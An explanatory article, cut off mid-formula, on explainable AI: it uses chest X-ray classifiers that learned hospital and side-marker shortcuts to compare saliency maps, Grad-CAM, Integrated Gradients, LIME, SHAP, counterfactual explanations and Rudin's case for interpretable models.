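# Tools that explain machine-learning decisions: what they can tell people, and the demand for them

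## What an explanation of a machine-learning decision is, and who asks for one

In machine learning, people make software by supplying examples from which a fitting procedure works out the rules. The result, called a model, can sort photographs, score loan applications or continue a sentence, but it comes with no statement of the rules it applies. An explanation of a machine-learning decision is an account of why a model gave a particular output. Explanation tools are the methods and products that supply these accounts, and the research field behind them is usually called explainable AI, or XAI.

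People wanted software to explain its decisions before today's models existed. In the 1970s MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules that had led to a diagnosis because people had written every rule by hand. Software that learns from examples has no such rules to list.

### From pixels to a score

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a number for each category it covers. Researchers commonly shrink a chest X-ray, for example, to 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 brightness values. A convolutional neural network, long the standard type of image classifier, lays a small grid of numbers called weights over one patch of the picture, multiplies each brightness value by the weight on top of it, and adds up the products. Then it moves to the next patch. The sum is high where the patch matches the pattern in the weights, such as a bright vertical edge.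 Each later layer repeats the operation on the previous layer's sums, and after many layers a high value may indicate something as large as a rib.

DenseNet-121, the network in most of the X-ray studies below, ends with a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells over the film, each holding one value per learned pattern. In its usual form the network averages each pattern over the grid, which gives values x₁, x₂ and so on, and computes the score for a disease as a weighted sum:

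score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

A final formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probability passes a threshold chosen in advance, the software flags the disease.

A training program, rather than a person, sets the network's weights. It usually starts with a network already trained on everyday photographs, runs labelled X-rays through it, measures how far each output is from its label, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The network can come to rely on anything in the images that lowers the error, even if it is unrelated to the lungs.

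Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used a version of the network with 6,963,081 weights and other fitted numbers. Anyone with the file can print all of them, but a single weight means nothing alone, because its effect depends on the values that reach it and on what every later layer does with the result. A person can work out how much each of the 49 cells added to the weighted sum at the end, but not what x₁ stands for, because no one defined it. Under guidelines for medical prediction models, researchers should report every variable and its coefficient, and Zech and colleagues concluded that deep learning cannot meet that standard.

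### The X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

The following sections use their study as a running example. They tested whether a pneumonia classifier that does well at the hospitals where it was trained also does well elsewhere, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

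Much of the 0.931 score came from recognizing the hospital where a film was taken. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films, so a rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film scored 0.861. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films. The metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's side helped identify the hospital, but in a sample of 100 NIH films, nearly three quarters of the image's 49 cells were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty.

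Even if a network can detect the hospital, a pneumonia classifier may not use it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls the first cue encoding and the second cue reliance, and recommends experiments that manipulate the suspected cue. Zech and colleagues had already run such an experiment. They built five training sets with the same size and overall pneumonia rate, and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals.

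| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, new films from the same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital a film came from was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the model scored higher on films from the hospitals it was trained on and lower on films from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 films there showed pneumonia. The model did significantly worse at outside hospitals in only three of five comparisons.

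A more extreme case came two years later, with COVID-19. Several teams had reported accurate COVID-19 detectors trained on positive films from one source and negative films from another, so a model could separate the two groups by any difference between the sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models of this kind on 408 positive films, collected from journal figures and websites, with the NIH films as negatives. On films from the Valencia region of Spain, the models lost half of their predictive performance. To find out why, the team computed saliency maps, which mark the areas of an image that most influenced a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the side markers, and also film edges and the diaphragm.

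The team then checked the maps by experiment. When they swapped the side markers in one pair of films, the negative film's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, enough to move a model from 0.1% to 99.9% certainty. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. DeGrave and colleagues also warned that a test at a new hospital can miss the problem. A network can infer a patient's sex or the angle of the X-ray at any hospital, and if those correlate with the disease in both the training data and the new hospital's data, the network can still score well by relying on them. Such features, which correlate with the right answer in the training data but not in general, are called spurious features, and a model that relies on them has learned a shortcut.

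These were research models, and DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of them was probably rare or nonexistent. The failure is also not universal. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review of six studies, includes a chest CT model whose AUC fell only from 0.91 to 0.90 at outside sites. How people assemble the data seems to matter a good deal. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative films in COVIDx, an early open dataset that computer scientists assembled, but none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

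The example still applies to newer models. *RoentMod* (2025) used an image generator to add one disease to otherwise clear films and found that predictions for unrelated diseases changed too, in every model tested, including two foundation models (large models trained broadly for later reuse). Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a DenseNet-121 on NIH films and tested it on films from Stanford and Hanoi. Its average AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose in Hanoi, where the labels were cleaner. But its yes-or-no decisions became much less reliable when thresholds set on NIH films were used elsewhere. The model caught 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at NIH and 0.8% at Stanford.

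### Kinds of explanation, and ways to be right

A local explanation concerns a single output, such as why the model flagged a particular X-ray. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over many inputs, such as a reliance on side markers. Local explanations can provide a global one only if someone collects enough of them. Janizek told the Allen School that a system may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, with its problems becoming visible only over many.

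Even a local question can be ambiguous. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish "why a husky?" from "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?", and argue that researchers have never agreed which of these a saliency map should answer. A radiologist may likewise want to know why the model scored pneumonia high, or why it preferred pneumonia to a collapsed section of lung, and the same map may not answer both questions.

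Saliency maps are post-hoc explanations, computed for a model that is already trained and wasn't designed to be readable. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, whose decision steps people can follow. The crude rule that ranks Mount Sinai above NIH is one example, and its advantage is that any doctor who reads it can immediately see that it isn't a diagnosis. A serious version might score signs that radiologists name, such as clouding in the lower lung, and add up the scores using published weights. A model with a short formula can still be hard to interpret. DeGrave and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, one of the simplest models in statistics, but its inputs were 1,024 unnamed features from a neural network. The formula was no easier to read in medical terms, and the model did no better at new hospitals.

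Whether an explanation is good depends on whether a person is judging its faithfulness, plausibility or usefulness. Faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computes. Plausibility is how right it looks to a person. Usefulness is the measured improvement in a person's performance on a task when they are shown the explanation. If a chest X-ray classifier relies on the side marker in the corner of the film, a map that highlights that corner is faithful but looks implausible. A map that highlights the lung looks plausible but misrepresents what the classifier computes. The faithful map would be very useful to an engineer looking for the fault, but much less useful to a doctor who still has to find out whether the patient is ill.

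A plausible map is also a poor sign that the diagnosis is correct. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, and for DenseNet-121 the typical values were much the same for correct and wrong flags. At NIH, sorting flags by this measure separated right from wrong no better than chance (0.484, where 0.5 is chance), while sorting them by the distance between the model's score and its threshold reached 0.646. In Hanoi the map measure did better than chance, at 0.618, but still worse than the model's own score. The study had no human readers, so it did not measure usefulness directly, but it suggests that a doctor who trusted a flag because the map fell on the chest would often have trusted the wrong ones.

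A network can encode information without relying on it, so a faithful description of what part of the network responds to may not explain its decision. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found that one component of a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, concentrated on the printed text in the corner in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. Yet when they switched the component off in a diagnostic model, the predicted label changed in 4.9% of the films where it had concentrated on the corner and 5.2% of the rest. They take this to mean that other components carry the same information, but the results are equally consistent with a classifier that never used the text.

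### Four groups and their questions

The developer, who builds or maintains the model, asks what is wrong with it. The answer needs to be global, and the developer needs to be able to act on it by collecting other data or retraining. Zech and colleagues faced this question when a network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays without error. They had to look through the images to discover that the two departments used scanners from different makers, and that the system stored the emergency X-rays with the colours inverted.

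The operator, such as a radiologist or a loan officer, works with the model's outputs and must decide whether to accept each one. This decision comes up constantly, and at the three sites in the study by Chapagai and colleagues, between 47% and 66% of flags were false alarms. Accepting a model's output when it is wrong is called overreliance. An explanation could help prevent this if it exposed a bad reason before the operator accepted the output. One typical shortcut, according to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model that relies on the tube will tend to miss patients who have just arrived and don't have one yet, and the emergency department most needs to find these patients.

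People affected by a decision want to know why it was made and what they can change. A refused credit applicant, for example, might learn that the same application would have passed with a smaller existing debt. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For an X-ray, the explanation may be that the model would have reported no COVID-19 if the image had another hospital's side marker. The patient could use this only to dispute the result.

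Auditors and regulators ask whether the process is lawful and sound. They care less about any single X-ray than about where the training data came from, how the model performed elsewhere, and whether it treats some groups worse. In some fields, the law also requires firms to give reasons for their decisions. Even people who study the same X-rays disagree about what regulators should demand. DeGrave and colleagues would require explainable AI for clinical use, while Chapagai and colleagues would base monitoring on the model's confidence rather than on saliency maps.

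### Five views

That disagreement is part of a wider one with five main positions. Defenders of post-hoc explanation would keep the most accurate model available and compute its reasons afterwards. Advocates of interpretable design say that where errors have serious consequences, people should build a model they can read. Researchers who take networks apart want to identify the features inside them and trace how these combine into an output. Others propose having language models explain their answers in words, for instance through chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Still others would focus on testing, because they think a model's record on well-chosen cases is better evidence than any account of its reasons. These groups disagree about whether explanations are faithful to the model, whether they improve people's judgment, and whether the spread of machine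 learning will bring customers willing to pay for them.

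## The case for explaining a trained model after the fact

The main methods for explaining a trained model date from 2013 to 2017. Their inventors mostly assumed that the most accurate models are also the hardest to understand. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) contrasted older rule-based systems, which people could follow but were not very accurate, with the image networks of the time, some with more than 200 layers. They wanted to keep the deep networks and add the explanation afterwards. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) generalized this approach. They wrote that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one is too hard to understand, so explaining it requires a simpler model that approximates it.

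Changing a network to make it readable can make it less accurate. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), works only on networks whose last layers average each pattern over the image and add up the averages. Rebuilding VGG-16, a standard image network, in that form raised its error rate on a large set of everyday photographs from 30.38% to 33.40%. Grad-CAM, proposed by Selvaraju and colleagues, doesn't require rebuilding the network, so the error rate stayed the same. DenseNet-121 already ends in the way CAM requires, so using CAM on it doesn't reduce its accuracy.

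Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had another reason for explaining a model without changing it. They wanted a tool that treats the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. A company could then use one tool to compare rival models of different kinds, and keep using it as new kinds are invented. They accepted that readable models suit some fields, but argued that a scoring formula with five to ten features is unsuitable for classifying text. They also thought accuracy on test data was a poor reason to trust a model. In one case they cite, patients' ID numbers correlated with the right answer in both the training and the test data. An explanation that listed the ID number as a reason would reveal this, but a high test score would not.

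In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) saw little practical value in describing a model's workings to the people its decisions affect. The leading networks of the time had more than ten million weights, while a person can hold about seven items in working memory. Firms also have reasons to keep their models secret. But a firm can tell a refused applicant what would have had to be different for the application to succeed, and the applicant can use that information without the firm disclosing its model.

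Only some of these methods work on any model. Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME and one version of Lundberg and Lee's method require only the ability to run the model. Methods based on gradients also require its weights, and Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM only for convolutional networks. An outside auditor who can submit X-rays to a model but can't access its weights can't use Grad-CAM or the other gradient-based methods.

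### The slope of the score

The oldest of these methods uses the gradient, which is a list of slopes. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the score changes when that pixel's brightness changes very slightly and the other pixels stay the same. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from a model simple enough to read, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

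S(I) = w·I + b

Here I is the image as a list of pixel values, w is a list with one weight per pixel, and b is a constant. The larger a pixel's weight, in either direction, the more that pixel matters. A deep network isn't a weighted sum of pixels, but very close to one particular image I₀ it behaves almost like one, and the slopes serve as its weights:

w = ∂S/∂I, at I = I₀

Software computes every slope in a single backward pass through the network. Training uses the same procedure, called backpropagation, to find how the error depends on each weight. Here the weights stay fixed, and the software finds how the score depends on each pixel. The saliency map shows the size of each slope, ignoring its sign. In a colour image, each pixel has one slope for each of the three colour channels, and the map shows the size of the largest.

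The map is a guide to sensitivity. Its bright spots are the pixels where the smallest change would move the score most. Because the map drops the signs, nobody can tell from it whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Nor does it give the pixel's share in the score that the image actually received, and the two can be very different. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has a single input:

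f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives x no importance, even though x is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, if a bright side marker on an X-ray has already raised the score as far as it can, making the marker slightly brighter won't change the score, and the map may not highlight it.

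### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM also uses slopes, but it takes them near the end of the network, where the values represent patterns larger than single pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because it captures fairly abstract patterns and keeps some record of where they occur in the image. In DenseNet-121, this layer outputs a 7 by 7 grid of values, called a feature map, for each learned pattern.

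The user picks a class, such as pneumonia, and the software takes the score y for that class before its conversion into a probability. For each pattern k, it computes the slope of y with respect to every cell of the feature map Aₖ, and averages the slopes over the Z cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The average αₖ measures how much pattern k counts towards pneumonia. The software then goes through the grid cell by cell, multiplies each pattern's value by its αₖ, adds up the products, and replaces any negative total with zero:

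map(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose there are only two patterns, with α₁ = 2 and α₂ = −1. A cell where the patterns have the values 3 and 4 gets 2×3 − 4 = 2 and appears on the map. A cell with the values 1 and 5 gets 2×1 − 5 = −3, which the map shows as zero. Finally, the software enlarges the grid to the size of the image, so each cell covers a 32-by-32-pixel square of a chest X-ray.

DenseNet-121's score is a constant b plus a weighted sum of pattern averages, so the slope in every cell is wₖ/49. Before the software removes the negative totals, the 49 values on the map add up to the score minus b, and each value is exactly how much its cell added in the network's last step. The map does not show how the many earlier layers turned pixels into patterns. Those layers also combine neighbouring patches repeatedly, so the values in one cell can depend on pixels well outside its square.

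Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative totals because they want only the evidence for the chosen class, and they expect negative cells to belong to something else in the picture. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class. But dropping the negative totals means a radiologist can't see on the map what counted against pneumonia. To show that, Selvaraju and colleagues offer a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients and so marks the regions whose removal would make the model more confident.

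One of their examples shows what a developer can gain. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. It was right on 82% of test images, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The team then added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, keeping the number of images per class the same. The retrained network was right on 90% of a more balanced test set.

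The maps marked faces and hair, and the researchers inferred that the network had learned a gender stereotype. They had good reason to, because it was misclassifying several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. A saliency map shows which pixels influenced the output, but not what the network computed from them. If the map of a chest X-ray has a bright patch over the lower lung, the network may have detected clouding from pneumonia, but it could just as well have detected a chest drain or the grain of a particular scanner. The side marker is unusually easy to interpret, because nothing in that corner of the film could be a good reason for a diagnosis.

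A map for one class also doesn't explain the final decision. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat almost invisibly, so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with more than 99.99% certainty. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still highlighted the right animals, which the researchers count as evidence that the method is robust. The maps are a reasonable guide to where the evidence for each animal lies, but someone who wanted to know why the network chose "airliner" would learn nothing from them.

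Elisha and colleagues add that people ask about both broad and narrow categories. Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat, and users can misread a map if they aren't told which distinction it concerns.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with the flat stretches that defeat the plain gradient. It produces an attribution, which is a number for each input feature that states its share in one output. The user first chooses a baseline, an input meant to contain no information. For images, this is usually a black picture. The software then moves from the baseline x′ to the actual image x in a straight line and adds up the gradients on the way:

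IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, it fades the image in from black in small steps, computes the slope for pixel i at each step, averages these slopes, and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the result within 5% of the exact value. In the single-input example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by 2 gives x an attribution of 1, the whole rise in the output.

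The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. This property, called completeness, is useful where the number itself matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums. But the attributions depend on which baseline the user chose. A black baseline causes a problem on chest X-rays, where air looks dark. A collapsed lung leaves an air-filled space, and any completely black pixel there gets an attribution of zero because its value equals its baseline value, even if the model depends heavily on the darkness in that space.

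Sundararajan and colleagues derived Integrated Gradients from requirements because they distrusted the usual tests of attribution methods. If deleting the pixels with the highest attributions lowers the score, the attributions may be right, or the network may be reacting to a picture unlike anything in its training data. One requirement was that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. Another was that two networks with the same output for every possible input must get the same attributions, even if their internal structures differ. They also argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable features equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples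 to the original uniqueness claims. They supply four new sets of requirements, each of which only Integrated Gradients meets within a particular class of attribution methods.

Developers learned from the attributions, although requirements about how the shares add up don't guarantee that anyone will. In a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a certain target, such as a protein, several atoms had identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. This led the team to find a design fault that made all atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds count equally. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the attributions showed that the name "Charles" had become a cue for a yes-or-no answer.

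On a photograph of a retina, the attributions were positive around the edges of lesions and negative inside them, and Sundararajan and colleagues took this to mean that the network focuses on the boundary. Grad-CAM's coarse grid could not show this much detail, but the interpretation is still an inference from location. The team acknowledged that they had not addressed interactions between features or the logic a network applies.

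### LIME, and the snow behind the wolves

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains a model's decisions without using gradients. To explain the classification of a photograph, it divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and runs the model on every copy. Then it fits a weighted sum that predicts the model's output from which patches were present, and gives the patches with the largest weights as the explanation.

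The fitting gives more importance to copies that resemble the original. Ribeiro and colleagues minimise this error:

error = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where f(z) is the model's output for the altered copy z, and g(z′) is the weighted sum's prediction from z′, a list with a 1 for each patch that is still there and a 0 for each grey one. The factor π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original x grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks. The user also limits the number of patches in the explanation, to ten, for example, so that a person can take it in.

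For text, LIME removes words instead of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages as being about Christianity or atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the messages held out for testing, but LIME's explanation of one decision included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

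LIME shows a user which parts of an input would change the output most if removed, according to a simple approximation that holds only near that input. Ribeiro and colleagues describe two ways the approximation can fail. The model may be too irregular even near the input for any weighted sum to fit, though the software can measure and report the poor fit. The chosen kind of parts may also be unable to express the model's reason. If a model classifies photographs as "retro" because of a sepia tint, no selection of patches can show that. Mount Sinai's colour-inverted emergency X-rays are a real example, because the inversion that distinguished them affected the whole image.

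The random copies and the settings also add uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to the randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified several sources of uncertainty in the fitting that users should not overlook. Wachter and colleagues found that simple local models can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance, even when it is the only variable. They doubted that anyone knew how to explain these limits to lay people.

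An experiment on telling wolves from huskies did the most to raise hopes for these tools. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. The model had misclassified a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf, and the other eight predictions were right. The students said whether they trusted the model to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Next they saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations, which for the misclassified husky showed patches of snow,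 and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Thirteen more students identified the cue after seeing the explanations, which is a big change for such a small group. But no comparison group looked at the photographs again without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. The task also suited the method unusually well. Snow fills whole patches of a photograph, is easy to name, and is clearly not part of a wolf. A subtle difference in contrast between two hospitals' scanners has none of these advantages. And because the experiment included only a bad model, we can't tell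 from the result whether the students became better at judging models or merely more suspicious of them. Later user studies examined that problem.

The students also saw only ten examples, which someone had picked well. A person responsible for a model can't read thousands of explanations, so Ribeiro and colleagues added a procedure that selects a small, varied set covering the features that matter most across many inputs. For text, the selected explanations together give something like a global explanation of the model. They left extending the procedure to images as future work, because a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in the next.

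### Shapley values and a loan application

Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME and five other methods produce the same kind of explanation, a starting value plus one number per feature. To find the right numbers, they used a rule from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Their method, SHAP, treats the features as the participants and the model's output as the proceeds.

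Take an invented model that estimates the probability that a bank will approve a loan, using only the applicant's income and existing debt. With neither feature known, the best estimate is the average over all applicants. For one particular applicant, the estimates are:

| Features known | Approval probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Income only | 0.60 |
| Debt only | 0.30 |
| Income and debt | 0.35 |

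The applicant ends up 0.15 below the average, and the task is to divide this difference between income and debt. How much each feature adds depends on which comes first, so the Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| Debt, then income | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.075 | −0.225 |

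The two values add up to −0.15, as they should. For any number of features M, the formula for feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of other features, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, this share is always ½. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i is added to S.

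Lundberg and Lee justify this choice with three properties. The starting value and the attributions must add up to the model's output. A feature that is absent from the input must get an attribution of zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its attribution must not go down. They show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with all three properties.

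LIME's usual settings don't guarantee them. Suppose LIME fitted a weighted sum to the four probabilities in the loan example and halved a combination's importance for each missing feature. Income would get about +0.067 and debt about −0.233, and the sum would predict 0.356 for the applicant instead of 0.35. Lundberg and Lee found the only way of assigning importance to the combinations that makes the fit return the Shapley values. Their program Kernel SHAP uses it, so in that respect it is LIME with different settings.

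Exact computation soon becomes impractical because the number of combinations doubles with every added feature. Twenty features give more than a million combinations, and an image can easily have more than twenty patches. Kernel SHAP therefore uses a sample of combinations.

Lundberg and Lee define the "income only" output as the model's average output for people with this applicant's income. The usual shortcut is to combine this income with the debts of all applicants, as if income and debt were unrelated. If people with high incomes tend to have large mortgages, the shortcut will run the model on combinations that rarely occur, and the resulting values may differ from those the definition would give.

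Shapley values divide the difference between this applicant's result and the average result among the features. They don't show what would happen if a feature changed, so the value of −0.225 for debt does not mean that paying off the debt would raise the probability by 0.225. In one of Lundberg and Lee's examples, an invented sickness score is 2 for a patient with both fever and cough, 5 for a patient with only one of them, and 0 for a patient with neither. A patient with both symptoms gets a Shapley value of +1 for each, yet if the cough went away, the score would rise from 2 to 5. The values correctly divide up the total, but the averaging hides how the symptoms interact.

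Methods with a mathematical basis can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients and Shapley values on a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, starting from a baseline of zero for both. For the inputs 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to the first, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values attribute half to each input, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

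### What would have changed the decision

A refused applicant probably cares more about what to do next than about shares. Suppose the bank approves loans at a probability of 0.50 or more, and the applicant with 0.35 earns £40,000 and owes £20,000. The four probabilities above don't cover a different debt, so the bank has to run the model on new values. Suppose it finds that, with the same income, the probability reaches 0.50 when the debt is £12,000. The counterfactual explanation is then: "We refused the loan because you owe £20,000. If you had owed £12,000, we would have approved it."

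Wachter and colleagues set up the search for such a statement as a compromise between two aims. The new input x′ should produce the desired output y′, and it should stay as close as possible to the real input x. The software looks for the x′ that minimises:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalizes missing the desired output, and d is the distance between the two inputs. The software raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target.

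The advice depends largely on how distance is measured. If an income of £55,000 would also have won the applicant approval, the £8,000 change in debt is smaller in pounds than the £15,000 change in income. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by that feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how far people typically are from the middle value. If this is £4,000 for debt and £10,000 for income, the debt change counts as 2.0 and the income change as 1.5, so the "closest" explanation is now about income. Because both explanations are true of the model, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals and choosing ones they can act on.

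They tried the method on a small, 941-weight network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam (LSAT) score and their race. With a plain distance measure, the search returned fractional and negative values for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1. When they allowed only those two values, it returned impossible earlier grades instead, such as −1.6. The adjusted distance produced usable statements, such as that one student would have had an average predicted grade with an LSAT score of 34.0. A Black student would have had an average predicted grade if their score had been 33.5 and their race had been "white".

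The second statement is evidence that the network treated the student differently because of race. The first statement, which doesn't mention race, isn't evidence that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on. An auditor who wanted to rule out discrimination would need statistics on many decisions, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge.

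Counterfactuals also ignore cause and effect. In a diabetes dataset, one woman's counterfactual was that her risk score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. This assumes that her insulin could change while everything else in her body stayed the same. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain. They add that an important use of counterfactuals is checking for mistakes in the data. If the bank has recorded the wrong debt, the applicant can see that the wrong figure affected the decision.

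Useful counterfactuals are harder to find for images. The closest image that changes a network's answer usually differs from the original by a faint disturbance that people can barely see, like the one that made a network label a picture of a dog and a cat as an airliner. It is a correct counterfactual for the network, but a radiologist learns nothing from it. The search has to be limited to realistic images, and in 2017 Wachter and colleagues thought that counterfactuals would not be reliable for images until researchers had found a way to do this. DeGrave and colleagues in effect made a counterfactual by hand when they swapped the side markers. This worked because both films still looked like ordinary X-rays and because the team already suspected the marker.

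## The case for models that are interpretable by design

All the methods so far start with a model that people can't read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, says she thinks that where a mistake can damage people's health or take away their liberty, developers should build a readable model instead of explaining an unreadable one.

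She argues that a post-hoc explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, it could replace the original. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. If the two models agree in 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a judge who reads one can't tell whether it is wrong. She also makes the empirical claim that in many high-stakes tasks a readable model is as accurate as a black box. If that is true, people who choose a black box with an explanation for those tasks risk being misled without gaining any accuracy.

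A model that imitates another can mislead people about how the original works, even when their outputs match. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Their formula depended on race even after they allowed for age and criminal history, so they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks this doesn't follow. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear imitation may use race to make up for nonlinear patterns it can't reproduce.

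The first step of the argument applies better to some methods than to others. LIME's weighted sum is a stand-in for the model, but a counterfactual reports the model's own output for one changed input, so it is exact for that input. Rudin instead objects that counterfactuals don't help a person combine the model's output with facts the model never received. The first step shows that no summary of a black box can be complete, and she would accept such summaries if people called them "summaries of predictions" or "trends". The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about accuracy.

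### Rules, points and curves

Her best-known evidence is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet on data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions, both for arrest and for no arrest.

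It looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS derived it from the data. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

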